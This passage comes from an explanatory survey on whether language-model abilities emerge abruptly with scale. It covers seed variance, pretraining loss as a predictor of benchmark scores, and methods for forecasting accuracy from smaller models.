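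Another objection was that any curve would look continuous if enough model sizes were plotted, since adding one parameter is unlikely to take a model from guessing to 90% accuracy. Wei thought this was reasonable in theory but said it missed the point, which was that scores stay flat up to some size and then rise, and nobody could extrapolate the rise from the flat part.

### When a smooth metric counts as a forecast

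Wei said that a smooth metric would be very significant if it let researchers predict the score they care about. A smooth metric found after the large model is finished doesn't let them do that, and neither did the loss curves from his earlier work.

In 2023, Wei left open whether a researcher could use the accuracy and cross-entropy of several small models to extrapolate the cross-entropy of a large one, and then convert that into an exact-match score. A smooth loss curve suggests that the score will rise eventually, but Wei thought that researchers had not studied the relationship well enough to say when, or how accurately they could predict it.

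Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that Schaeffer and colleagues did not explain how to predict which metrics would show an abrupt improvement, or when. In that sense, Li said, the abilities were still unpredictable.

The survey also questions how well the evidence from Schaeffer and colleagues supports the word "smooth". The GPT-3 curves have visible irregularities, and Schaeffer and colleagues reported no statistical test of their claim that the data qualitatively matched their mathematical model. They also plotted accuracy on a logarithmic vertical axis when they enlarged the test set. On some tasks, accuracy rose from less than 10% to nearly 100% at the largest model, which the survey considers a jump by any standard.

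Both descriptions of that rise can be true. By Schaeffer and colleagues' formula, raising the success rate per token from 0.63 to 0.99 raises accuracy on a five-token answer from about 10% to 95%. For the user, the model goes from almost always failing to almost always succeeding.

The survey's last objection is to their search for jumps across BIG-bench, which counted a result as emergent only if its emergence score exceeded 100. The survey suggests that scores between 20 and 100 might qualify too. To show how strict the cut-off is, it gives the example of four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. Most people would call that a jump, but its emergence score is only 8.5, which is below even the survey's proposed range. The example is better evidence of a weakness in the emergence score than of where the cut-off should be.

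### Training the same model hundreds of times

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2026) suggests that both sides have overlooked luck. Most scaling curves include only one training run at each model size. A *random seed* fixes the random choices in a run, such as the model's initial parameters and the order of its training examples. Two models whose training differs only in the seed can end up with different abilities.

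To measure how much the outcomes vary, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers on two tasks. In the counting task, a model receives two numbers, such as 5 and 9, and writes every number from the first to the second. In the addition task, it writes the digits of a sum in reverse order, with hints that mark their positions. The counting models trained on examples up to length 30 and were tested at length 60, while the addition models trained on examples up to length 35 and were tested at length 40. The researchers trained 250 models of each size on counting and 200 on addition.

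At many model sizes, the addition runs fell into two clusters, one that handled the longer sums well and one that mostly failed. A scaling curve could therefore look very different depending on the seed. On the counting task, with the same data and training settings, one seed produced a sudden jump as the models grew and another produced a nearly straight line.

The most common accuracy also jumped at a certain size, but that jump came from a gradual shift in the odds of different results. Other statistics changed more gradually across the same sizes. For addition, the share of runs with accuracy above 20% rose steadily, as did the average accuracy of those runs, except for a sharper change between two and three layers.

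The distribution itself changed suddenly once, on addition. Successful runs first appeared in appreciable numbers when the models reached three layers, or a width of two attention heads (components that let the model draw information from earlier tokens). Zhao and colleagues take this to be the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs still failed until the models were larger, so a researcher with one run per size could easily overestimate the minimum.

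### A continuous version of exact match

Because exact match fails an answer for one wrong token, Schaeffer and colleagues' argument might explain the two clusters. Zhao and colleagues checked this with a continuous error. For each test answer, they took the largest loss on any single token, and then averaged over the answers:

error = average over answers of maxᵢ [−ln p(answer tokenᵢ | question, earlier correct tokens)]

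Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, and the model gives nine of them a probability of 0.99 and the tenth a probability of 0.05. The average loss is 0.31, but the largest is 3.00. The researchers chose the largest because errors were rare and an average would hide them. If the largest loss is below ln 2 (about 0.69), every correct token has a probability above one half, so a model that always writes its most probable token will get the whole answer right. Unlike exact match, the largest loss changes gradually as the probabilities change.

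The addition runs still fell into two clusters. On counting, the failed runs were more spread out but still formed a visible bump in the distribution. The largest loss is arguably an unusually harsh continuous metric, since one bad token determines the result for an answer. That concern doesn't apply to the experiments on larger models, which used ordinary log-likelihood.

For those experiments, Zhao and colleagues used Qwen2.5 language models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Training such models from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so they reset the weights of the final attention layer and the output layer to random values and continued training on a mixture of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

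When MMLU made up 5% of the mixture, most of the 80 smaller models scored close to 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing, because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, they split into one group near 0% and another at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored about 25% or higher. The 1.5-billion-parameter models consistently reached that level at 10%.

With the 10% mixture, log-likelihoods also formed more than one cluster, and a statistical test rejected a single-peaked distribution (p < 0.001). Loss on the training text had one smooth peak across the 80 runs. Random variation in this loss therefore doesn't explain the split, and the loss couldn't have shown which models had learned to answer the questions.

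A third set of experiments used a grammar task in which small transformers turn statements into questions. The training examples fit two rules, moving the first auxiliary verb in the sentence or moving the main one, as English requires. For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", the correct question is "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?" Models with three layers scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. With six layers, most scored 100% but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule, and the models' log-likelihoods split in the same way.

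### Reports that rest on one training run

Suppose the chance that a run succeeds is 0.2 for small models, 0.5 for medium and 0.8 for large, and that successful runs score 90% while failed ones score 5%. The average score rises steadily with size, from 22% to 48% to 73%. Now imagine many developers who each train one model of each size and report their results accurately. About a third would report a jump at the medium model, and another third would report it at the large one. A fifth would report a drop in score from one size to the next.

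Adding a continuous metric to each of these reports would not reveal the average curve, because the metric would describe the same three runs and would not show how much other runs vary. Zhao and colleagues conclude that a forecast needs to give both the probability of success at a larger size and the likely performance if the run succeeds.

A developer also shouldn't conclude from one failed run that an ability requires a larger model, because another run with the same model size, data and settings might succeed. Repeating the largest training runs would usually be far too expensive, but a developer can repeat smaller ones and report how many runs each point on a curve represents.

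Luck may also explain one of Wei's favourite examples, tasks on which scores fall as models grow and then spike. He doubted that any change of metric would smooth such a curve. In the counting experiments, the average score also fell and then rose as models got wider, but the average among successful runs improved steadily. The dip came from a temporary fall in the share of runs that succeeded. Nobody has shown that the same thing happened in the large models Wei had in mind.

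### How far small models carry

Researchers can repeat an experiment hundreds of times with small models, but these may not behave like the models that developers release. Zhao and colleagues tested their smallest transformers on problems longer than any in training, where results vary a lot between seeds. Their Qwen experiments randomised only part of a trained model, and the better cluster included models that had learned to write a valid option but little else, so the split is largely about answer format rather than knowledge. Success also became much more common in the larger models. These results suggest that seeds matter most for abilities a model can only just learn, which reports of emergence also tend to feature.

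Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, studied a much smaller model, with 3.6 million parameters, that learned to write Shakespeare one character at a time. They trained it with five seeds and examined the words it produced. Around epochs 230 to 250 (an epoch is one pass through the training text), the variety of misspelled words peaked before collapsing, and the average length of correct words began to climb from about 1.5 characters to 2.5. The statistical pattern of word use changed at the same time, but neither training loss nor validation loss showed any break.

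Hong and Hong argue that a metric artefact can't explain this, because they measured several continuous quantities. But most of those quantities depend on whether a string of characters appears in the training vocabulary. To write "you", the model must get three characters right, and "yo" scores zero. This is exact match on a short answer, so the formula p^L predicts a sharp rise for longer words even if accuracy on individual characters improves steadily. They also note that they tested only one architecture and one dataset. Their result is weak evidence of a sudden change inside the model, though it shows how much a smooth loss curve can leave out.

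Evidence from many finished models suggests gradual change. The survey reports that Sun and Wang analysed 1,186 models on six benchmarks and 4,569 models on six harder ones, and found no sharp transition on any of the twelve. However, pooling the models could smooth the curve. If each model family acquires an ability at a different size, the average score will rise gradually even if every family's score jumps.

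### Why not publish both?

These arguments don't justify withholding a continuous metric. Someone who agrees with Wei that 37 is simply wrong can still want to know whether the probability of 38 is rising. Wei and colleagues themselves published loss curves beside benchmark scores. In the Qwen experiments, log-likelihood separated groups of weak models that looked identical in accuracy.

Wei's arguments are more relevant to which number goes in the headline. A reader who saw only the share of correct digits would greatly overestimate how many sums the model gets right, and leading with the pass rate prevents that mistake. Having the developer choose the continuous metric before training the large model also helps, since anyone who tries enough metrics afterwards will probably find one that improves smoothly.

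The two sides agree on more than the word "mirage" suggests. Quanta Magazine notes that nobody disputes that large models can complete tasks that smaller ones can't. In an interview with Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, Schaeffer agreed that bigger models perform better, but said there was no evidence that the whole was greater than the sum of its parts. Wei accepts that performance on some tasks jumps under exact match but improves smoothly under another metric.

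They disagree about how many jumps remain after accounting for the metric, and about whether a remaining jump means that something changed suddenly inside the model. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats the second question as open. Krakauer and colleagues, whose work the survey discusses, argue that no benchmark curve, smooth or abrupt, could settle it. They would call an ability emergent only if researchers had identified a simpler internal mechanism that explains the behaviour without reference to individual weights. According to the survey, most of the 137 abilities on Wei and colleagues' list have not been tested against that standard.

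## The case for tracking capability against training loss

Most of the disputed charts plot benchmark scores against model size or training compute, and neither is a good measure of how much a model has learned. LLaMA-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023, outscored GPT-3 on MMLU even though it used less training compute and had 13 billion parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion. Meta had trained it on more text and filtered that text better. Plotting these two models by size would make ability appear to fall with scale.

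Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, put pretraining loss on the horizontal axis instead. A small model that trains for a long time can reach the same loss as a large model that trains briefly, which puts both at the same point on that axis. Plotting against loss also deals with a problem in the LaMDA results, where the largest models had more parameters and had also seen more text.

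It isn't obvious that pretraining loss should predict benchmark performance. The probability of a correct answer is exp(−loss) only when the loss is measured on that answer. Pretraining loss is an average over all the training text, most of which has nothing to do with any benchmark. Two models could reach the same average, one by getting better at arithmetic and the other by getting better at song lyrics.

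### One corpus, 31 models

Du and colleagues trained two models, with 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, on 3 trillion tokens each, and a third, with 32 billion parameters, on 2.5 trillion. They saved a checkpoint about every 43 billion tokens, which gave roughly 70 for each of the smaller models and 58 for the largest. They tested the checkpoints on six English and six Chinese benchmarks, with tasks ranging from trivia and reading comprehension to professional exams and mathematical word problems. All three models used the same tokenizer and a design similar to LLaMA's, and they trained on the same corpus, which had four English tokens for every Chinese one.

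On each benchmark, the points from the three models fell on a single curve. For example, at a loss of about 2.00, checkpoints from models of different sizes had indistinguishable scores on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge. The rank correlation between loss and score on that benchmark was −0.996, where −1 would mean that every drop in loss came with a higher score. Loss and scores both improve as training goes on, so this high correlation is weaker evidence than the overlap between models. When Du and colleagues plotted the same scores against compute, the models fell on different curves on most tasks.

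Checkpoints from the middle of a run may behave differently from finished models because the learning rate is still high. Du and colleagues therefore trained 28 smaller models from scratch, each with a learning-rate schedule that ended when its training did. The models had 300 million to 6 billion parameters and were trained on 33 to 500 billion tokens. The finished models also fell on shared curves, and their intermediate checkpoints followed the same trend with more scatter.

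Models of different sizes also mostly shared one curve per task within each of two families from other developers, LLaMA and Pythia. Du and colleagues read the LLaMA losses and scores off published charts. For Pythia, an open family with public checkpoints, they computed the loss themselves.

### A threshold near a loss of 2.2

On eight of the 12 benchmarks, scores improved from the start of training. On the other four (MMLU, the Chinese exam C-Eval, the word problems of GSM8K and a Chinese translation of GSM8K), all three models scored at the level of guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then their scores began to rise.

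Based on this result, Du and colleagues proposed a new definition of emergence, in which an ability is emergent if it is absent in models with higher pretraining loss and present in models with lower loss. Under this definition, a small model can gain an emergent ability by training for longer, so the ability doesn't appear at a fixed model size.

The scaling law of Hoffmann and colleagues shows how far the size can move. Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026), in *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, fitted it to small models trained on one open corpus:

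loss = 1.35 + 205/N^0.283 + 16,597/D^0.435

Suppose that some ability appeared on this corpus at a loss of 2.5. With 30 billion tokens of training text, a model would need about 550 million parameters to reach it. With 10 billion tokens it would need about 3.5 billion parameters, and with 3 billion tokens no model of any size would get there, because the first and last terms alone add up to 2.60. (The fitted constants have wide error margins, so the exact sizes mean little.)

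Du and colleagues then checked whether the threshold came from using accuracy as the metric. They rescored MMLU and C-Eval with the probability of the correct option, which also stayed at chance until the loss reached the threshold. The Brier score started to improve earlier, but only from a much worse score to 0.75, the score for giving all four options equal probability. If the correct answers are spread evenly over four letters, a model that always answers A with complete confidence averages 1.5. Learning to give each letter equal probability would halve its score without making it any better at identifying correct answers.

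In one of Schaeffer and colleagues' tests, LaMDA's jumps on four BIG-bench tasks disappeared under the Brier score. But Du and colleagues infer from the size of the published values that Schaeffer and colleagues had divided each score by the number of options. If so, guessing would score 0.25 on the two tasks with two options, 0.1875 on the task with four and 0.16 on the task with five, and only the largest LaMDA model did better than guessing. The smooth improvement of the smaller models would then have only brought them closer to the level of guessing.

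### Other explanations for the threshold

Du and colleagues used 14,042 MMLU questions, enough to rule out a small test set as the explanation for the flat stretch. The standard error of a score near 25% is about 0.4 percentage points, so an accuracy of 27% would have been distinguishable from chance. The case is less clear for GSM8K, which has 1,319 problems, because a model that solves one in 2,000 would score zero about half the time.

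Late learning of the answer format is a more serious possibility. MMLU asks for a letter, and a model may know the right answer before it has learned to connect each option with its letter. Its accuracy and the probability it gives the correct letter would both stay at 25% however much it knew, so the two continuous metrics can't rule this explanation out. The problem is real, as Falcon-7B did much better on written-out ARC answers than on lettered ones. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues avoided multiple-choice accuracy for early checkpoints because such models often answer inconsistently in that format. Brier scores worse than 0.75 also fit this explanation, since a model that favours certain letters regardless of the question would get them.

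Two of Du and colleagues' own results count against the idea that MMLU's threshold comes from its multiple-choice format. RACE, a reading test, has a similar prompt to MMLU, with multiple-choice exam questions and worked examples, yet scores on it rose from the start, so the models could apparently handle the format at losses well above 2.2. GSM8K has the same threshold as MMLU, even though the model writes out its reasoning and a final answer instead of choosing a letter. Du and colleagues think RACE and MMLU differ because of difficulty, since RACE supplies the article its questions are about, while MMLU requires the model to know the subject already.

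The letter format can't explain the threshold on GSM8K, but exact match might. A word problem takes several steps, all of which usually have to be right, and Schaeffer and colleagues' formula predicts that accuracy on such a task will stay flat and then rise even if each step improves smoothly. Du and colleagues didn't rescore GSM8K with a continuous metric. Qin and colleagues measured the bits per byte of the reference answers to GSM8K and other hard benchmarks, using models too weak to solve many of the problems, and found that the average improved smoothly as held-out loss fell. A better test of the letter format's effect would compare the log-likelihoods of MMLU's written-out options at checkpoints with losses above and below 2.2. If the correct options became more likely than the wrong ones before loss fell to 2.2, the format would explain most of the threshold on MMLU.

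The word "threshold" may also suggest too sharp a change. *SuperValid* (2026), a method for predicting capability from loss, uses a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that flattens out at chance when loss is high and at a perfect score when it is low. Here is an invented one for an exam with four options:

score = 0.25 + 0.75 ÷ (1 + exp(10 × (loss − 1.8)))

| Loss | Score |
|---|---|
| 2.3 | 25.5% |
| 2.2 | 26.3% |
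| 2.0 | 33.9% |
| 1.8 | 62.5% |

On a chart, this exam would seem to have a threshold near a loss of 2.2, although nothing special happens there. Either way, nobody could predict the rise from noisy scores near 25%. But a curve like this is no reason to think something changed suddenly inside the model.

All the evidence below a loss of 2.2 comes from three training runs. The 28 smaller models stayed close to chance on the four benchmarks, so they confirm only the flat part of the curve. Zhao and colleagues' experiments with random seeds showed that single runs can be very misleading, but luck is unlikely to explain why performance rose at the same loss in three models of such different sizes. The three runs also have visible tipping points on three BIG-bench tasks from Wei and colleagues' list.

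### What has to stay the same

Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, used more than 6,000 checkpoints to find out which parts of the set-up matter. They compared each model's held-out loss on general text with its loss on the correct answers to nine benchmarks. For each way of training a model, the points followed a curve of this form:

benchmark loss = K × (text loss − E₁)^κ + E₂

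E₁ and E₂ are the lowest losses that models trained on a given corpus can reach on the text and on the benchmark, and K and κ are fitted constants.

Training on a different corpus moved the curve a lot, and removing duplicate documents moved it slightly. Model size, context length (how much text a model can consider at once) and optimizer settings had little or no effect. The same was true of the tokenizer, as long as the researchers measured loss in bits per byte. Replacing the transformer with Mamba, which keeps a running summary of the text instead of using attention, also hardly moved the curve. One group of models from another team departed from the pattern, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues tentatively attributed this to a difference in how those models reuse parameters.

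Loss on the correct answer can improve without accuracy improving, though. Mamba never beat chance on the harder ARC questions, even though its loss on the correct answers followed the curve. The wrong answers may have become more probable too, as with LaMDA.

In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained hundreds of transformers with 4 to 134 million parameters to compare two positions for the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside a network in a stable range. When they plotted accuracy against loss, both designs followed the same trend on several easy benchmarks. They call this the *perplexity–capability correspondence* and say it no longer holds when the data changes.

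Qin and colleagues trained models with 14 to 600 million parameters on a limited stock of text. Some models trained on each document once, while others trained on the same documents up to 64 times or on paraphrases that another model had generated. Mean accuracy on five benchmarks followed a single curve when plotted against loss on 5 million held-out documents. They conclude that held-out loss is a "sufficient statistic" for capability, meaning that once you know a model's loss, knowing how it was trained doesn't help you predict its score. Since the evidence is an average over five benchmarks, models with the same loss could still differ in individual skills.

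Loss is less reliable for ranking models that are close together. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) compares a baseline with seven ways of altering the training text. Ranking the models by loss gave a different order from ranking them by accuracy. All seven alterations had higher mean accuracy than the baseline's 41.0%, but two reached only 41.2%. With gaps this small, the mismatch could be noise in the benchmarks.

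Two base models with the same held-out loss on the same text should get similar scores on the same short tasks, with the same prompts, if they learned from the same corpus or from repeats and paraphrases of it. The models can differ in size and training length, and probably in tokenizer if the loss is in bits per byte. Most of the models used as evidence for this claim have fewer than 1 billion parameters, and the largest has 65 billion.

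### Same loss, different skill

The condition covers only short tasks because of what Bertsch and colleagues found with long ones. They pretrained OlmPool, a set of 26 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters each, on the same 140 billion tokens in the same order, with the same tokenizer. The models differed in architectural details, such as normalization and whether some layers could attend only to nearby text. They then trained each model on another 10 billion tokens of long documents, a stage called *context extension*.

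On HELMET, a benchmark of tasks such as question answering over long inputs, scores at 32,000 tokens ranged from 29.9 to 56.4. Bertsch and colleagues used R², the share of the variation that a straight-line fit accounts for, to test how well earlier measurements predicted these scores.

| Predictor of HELMET score at 32,000 tokens | R² |
|---|---|
| Loss at the end of pretraining | 0.29 |
| Loss at the end of context extension | 0.06 |
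| Average bits per byte on 16 short benchmarks | 0.17 |
| HELMET at 8,000 tokens, before extension | 0.32 |
| Number of unfavourable design choices, out of four | 0.67 |

The four design choices were a type of normalization inside the attention layers, parameter sharing between parts of those layers, attention limited to nearby text, and pretraining on shorter inputs. Each usually did little harm alone, but combining three or more could cut the score by up to 47%.

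The low R² values partly reflect how similar the models were. Their averages on the short benchmarks all lay between roughly 0.67 and 0.70 bits per byte, and a predictor that barely varies can't explain much of the variation in scores. The correlation would probably be stronger across models with a wider range of losses. Even so, Du and colleagues' chart implies that models with similar loss should score similarly, and two of these models scored 26.5 points apart. The result also contradicts Lourie and colleagues' statement that loss fully captures capability when the data stays fixed.

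*OlmPool* (2026), a summary by the Allen Institute for AI, reports that the worst design still scored lower after 50 billion tokens of context extension than the Llama 3 design did after 1 billion.

Bertsch and colleagues also computed LongPPL, a version of perplexity that counts only tokens whose prediction depends on distant text, and found that it did correlate closely with HELMET scores. An average over all tokens can obscure how well a model uses distant text, because most tokens are predictable from the text just before them.

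One failure outside ordinary language involves models of molecules. In *How Well Do Large-Scale Chemical Language Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Sagawa and Kojima (2026) trained models to fill in hidden symbols in strings that represent molecules. They then used the models to predict chemical properties on 36 tasks, both by fine-tuning the whole model and by leaving it unchanged and training only a linear predictor on its internal representations.

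In one experiment, a model with 4.87 million parameters made four passes over its training data. Its held-out loss kept falling, as did its loss on the molecules from the 36 tasks. But fine-tuned performance soon levelled off, and on 26 of the 36 tasks the linear predictors tended to get worse as loss fell. Making the model larger usually improved both loss and predictions, so the relationship between them depended on how the researchers lowered the loss.

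These models are tiny, learn by filling in gaps and need extra training for every task, so they are weak evidence about a chatbot's exam scores. But they show that a model can improve steadily at its training objective while its representations become less useful for another task.

### Comparing losses between developers

The threshold of 2.2 applies only to Du and colleagues' corpus and tokenizer. It would equal 0.86 bits per byte if the average token covered 3.7 bytes, and 1.32 if the average token covered 2.4. So another developer can't tell which abilities its model has by checking whether the loss per token is below 2.2.

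*Apples to Apples?* (2026) shows how much the unit of loss affects a ranking. The paper compares 50 small models across ten languages and five vocabulary sizes, all trained on translations of the same text. Models with smaller vocabularies ranked higher on loss per token regardless of language, because their tokens are shorter. Measuring bits per byte removes most of this effect within one language, but it skews comparisons between languages because the same sentence takes a different number of bytes in each. Chinese, which needed the fewest bytes, always ranked last on this measure.

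The fairest comparison between languages used the total loss on each translated sentence, without dividing by its length. Du and colleagues could use one average loss for English and Chinese tasks because all their models used the same tokenizer and were trained on the same mix of languages.

To compare models trained on different corpora, Du and colleagues suggest measuring each model's loss on the same public text and correcting for vocabulary size. This makes the losses comparable, but models with equal losses can still differ in ability. Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured all their models on the same web pages, and the curves still moved when the training corpus changed. For instance, a model trained on many exam questions could do better on an exam than expected from its loss on web pages.

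The *SuperValid* method uses a separate validation text for each area of capability and relates the loss on that text to the average score on several benchmarks in the area. This should make the text more relevant to the skill being measured. Researchers still have to fit the curve relating loss to score on models whose scores are known, and the curve might not hold for a model trained on a very different corpus.

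### What a loss record should contain

A developer that publishes loss should identify the text it was measured on and say how much context the model had when predicting that text. A reader who sees only "validation loss" can't judge which skills it might track. Bertsch and colleagues measured perplexity on 11 held-out samples from different domains, and its R² with long-context skill was 0.39 for one set of Wikipedia articles but as low as 0.01 among the samples of academic text and code.

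Researchers should state whether they measured loss on text held out of training. Du and colleagues plotted training loss, which was reasonable because 93.4% of the documents in their corpus appeared only once. Training loss would have been misleading for Qin and colleagues' models that were trained on the same documents up to 64 times. Bits per byte is the most useful unit within a language, and publishing the average number of bytes per token would let readers convert it to loss per token.

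How often the developer saves checkpoints determines what the curve can show. Sagawa and Kojima saved one every quarter of a pass through the data and found that performance on the chemical tasks peaked before the end of the first pass. With one checkpoint per pass, they would have missed the peak. Du and colleagues saved one every 43 billion tokens. That interval is fine for the later part of a run of 3 trillion tokens but too long for the start, when loss falls fastest. Some of their smaller models finished training in less than one interval.

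*Smoothing*, which replaces each point on a curve with a weighted average of recent ones, can also distort the relationship between loss and scores. Early in training, LLaMA-65B appeared to score worse than smaller LLaMA models with the same loss. Du and colleagues suggest that Meta may have smoothed the loss or the scores before plotting them, which the unsmoothed numbers would have confirmed or ruled out. Smoothing the scores could produce this effect, because the smoothed score lags behind the actual score when it rises quickly. Smoothing the loss would make the plotted loss too high, so the model would look better than others at the same loss.

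The last item is the learning-rate schedule. Loss usually drops as the developer lowers the learning rate towards the end of a run, so a mid-run checkpoint and a finished model can have different losses after the same number of tokens. Lourie and colleagues reduced the squared error of a scaling law's predictions by 98% when they fitted it to runs in which the learning rate decayed. A reader who doesn't know the schedule could mistake the late drop for the effect of better data or a better design.

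One entry in such a record might give a loss of 0.82 bits per byte on a named public collection of English web pages that the developer excluded from training. It would also state that the loss was measured with 4,096 tokens of context and without smoothing, after 1.2 trillion training tokens at a constant learning rate. With benchmark scores from the same checkpoint and the prompts used, others could plot the model's scores against its loss, as Du and colleagues did.

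### After pretraining

Pretraining loss describes the base model, but most people use models that have had further training. Du and colleagues limited their claim to models without fine-tuning, and they cite earlier work by Tay and colleagues in which models with the same pretraining loss performed differently after fine-tuning.

*Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) reports a similar result for reasoning tasks. It compares models that differ only in *weight decay*, a setting that shrinks a model's parameters slightly at each update. Models with lower pretraining loss tended to reason better after fine-tuning. But some models with similar losses scored differently, and in three of the five groups some models with lower loss did worse. The weight decay setting that gave the lowest pretraining loss therefore did not always produce the best fine-tuned model.

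Reinforcement learning weakens the connection further. The model writes its own attempts at a task instead of learning to predict someone else's text, and an algorithm makes the attempts that earn a reward, such as those with a correct final answer, more likely. Suppose a base model solves a type of equation by careful working in 20% of its attempts and guesses wrongly in the rest. Reinforcement learning might raise the share of careful attempts, and so the pass rate, to 90% without teaching the model a new method. Its loss on web pages, few of which contain worked equations, might barely change.

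Pretraining loss also stays fixed during reinforcement learning. A developer can make many models from one base model by varying the amount of reinforcement learning, and a chart of pass rate against pretraining loss would put them all on the same vertical line, even if their pass rates were very different. The developer could measure held-out loss again after each stage, but this would mainly show how well the model still predicts ordinary text. The loss could even rise while the pass rate improves, because the model's writing style has moved away from that of web pages.

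## Does a continuous metric predict the binary result?

In 2023, Wei left open whether researchers could extrapolate a smooth score from small models to a large one and then convert it into the exact-match score they care about. If they can, that is probably the best reason to publish a continuous metric beside accuracy, because developers could estimate a model's abilities before paying to train it. Several groups have tried this, but their errors mean little unless we know how far they extrapolated, since almost any smooth curve fitted to a set of models will also pass close to a model that is only slightly larger.

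### GPT-4's coding forecast

OpenAI made one of the early forecasts, for GPT-4's pass rate on the programming problems of HumanEval. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes an approximate power law in training compute C:

−(mean of ln pass rate) = α × C^(−k)

The mean runs over the problems, and α and k are constants that OpenAI fitted to smaller models. The company registered its predictions before GPT-4 finished training. It set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the others into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* charts the results for the third-easiest group, which has 23 problems, and the curve accurately predicted GPT-4's score on them. The predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest group.

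OpenAI states that the smaller models were trained with "at most 1,000×" less compute than GPT-4. It's unclear whether this figure compares GPT-4 with the largest of these models or the smallest. The extrapolation was long if it refers to the largest, but could have been much shorter if it refers to the smallest.

The method leaves out the hardest problems because a small model that never solves a problem has a measured pass rate of 0, and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. PassUntil, the repeated-sampling method of Hu, Liu and colleagues, can measure pass rates as low as about one success in 100,000 attempts, but not lower. So the forecast can cover only problems that small models sometimes solve, which are the least likely to produce a surprise.

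A user also can't convert a correct forecast of the mean log pass rate into the share of attempts that will succeed. Two problems with pass rates of 0.9 and 0.1 have a mean log of −1.20, and so do two problems that both have a pass rate of 0.3. The average pass rate is 50% for the first pair and 30% for the second.

### From compute to log-likelihood to accuracy

Researchers can forecast accuracy on multiple-choice benchmarks in two steps. One curve predicts the log-likelihood of the correct answer from the amount of training, and another converts that log-likelihood into accuracy. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) used this method to forecast accuracy on ARC-Challenge, the harder set of ARC questions. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) extended the method to eight benchmarks and made the forecasts with less compute.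 It reports that earlier forecasts had used at least 5% of the compute of the model they predicted.

Their "ladder" consists of 16 small models in four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, each trained on 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The targets were two OLMo 2 models, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and one with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. The whole ladder used less than 1% of the two targets' combined compute. The smaller target used about 80 times as much compute as the largest ladder model, and the larger target used about 200 times as much.

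For the first step, Bhagia and colleagues fitted the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues to the bits per byte (BPB) of the correct answer, written out in full. For the second, they used an S-shaped curve, fitted to about 1,400 checkpoints of the small models. On MMLU, the results were:

BPB = 0.45 + 38.07/N^0.23 + 100.09/D^0.24

accuracy = 1 − 0.74 ÷ (1 + exp(−4.83 × (BPB − 0.62)))

The second formula gives an accuracy of 41% at 0.9 bits per byte (BPB), 48% at 0.8 and 56% at 0.7, so an error of 0.01 in the forecast BPB changes the forecast accuracy by less than one percentage point. The table shows how many percentage points the combined forecasts were from the targets' actual accuracy.

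| Benchmark | Questions | Error, 7 billion parameters | Error, 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 14,042 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | 1,954 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 1,221 | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | 500 | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 1,172 | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was about 4 points, but it varied widely across benchmarks. On MMLU the forecast was accurate enough to plan with. On ARC-Challenge it was about 10 points too low, because the first step overestimated the loss. Benchmarks whose scores fluctuated more between late checkpoints tended to have larger errors. Bhagia and colleagues also used the same ladder to predict the scores of a 32-billion-parameter model that used almost 600 times the compute of the largest ladder model. The errors grew overall but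 stayed within 3 points on HellaSwag, PIQA and Social IQa.

They left two other benchmarks, BoolQ and WinoGrande, out of the main results because the scores were too noisy. On BoolQ, the final error was misleadingly small because the errors in the two steps partly cancelled out. The forecast accuracy of the 7-billion-parameter model was only 1.8% off in relative terms, although the first step had missed the loss by 11.4% and the second step alone had missed the accuracy by 4.3%.

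Accuracy on lettered questions was even harder to predict, because small models score at the level of guessing and so show no trend to fit. Bhagia and colleagues had to use checkpoints from the target models' own training runs, up to about half of the 7-billion-parameter run and a quarter of the 13-billion-parameter one. They then predicted final MMLU accuracy to within 0.4 points, but this method requires a developer to pay for much of the training before making the forecast.

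These runs are also relevant to the threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU. In both target models, accuracy on lettered questions started at chance, then rose sharply on every benchmark at the same time, around step 70,000 in the smaller model and step 20,000 in the larger. Accuracy would be unlikely to rise at the same time on benchmarks of such different difficulty if each depended only on knowledge of its subject. More likely, the models were learning to answer with a letter.

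Forecasts were surprisingly accurate when they used the loss on ordinary web text instead of the loss on the correct answers. The average error fell to about 2 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and a little over 3 for the 13-billion-parameter one, mainly because the two ARC forecasts were off by no more than 2.5 points. But errors rose on MMLU and HellaSwag, which have by far the most questions and so give the most reliable comparison. Bhagia and colleagues recommend the task-specific loss as a general rule, because a new benchmark may have little in common with web text.

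### The probability of the wrong options

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues set out in 2024 to explain why benchmark results are so much harder to predict than pretraining loss. They broke the calculation of multiple-choice accuracy into steps and checked how closely the score followed training compute after each one:

ln P(correct) → P(correct) → P(correct) ÷ P(all options) → accuracy

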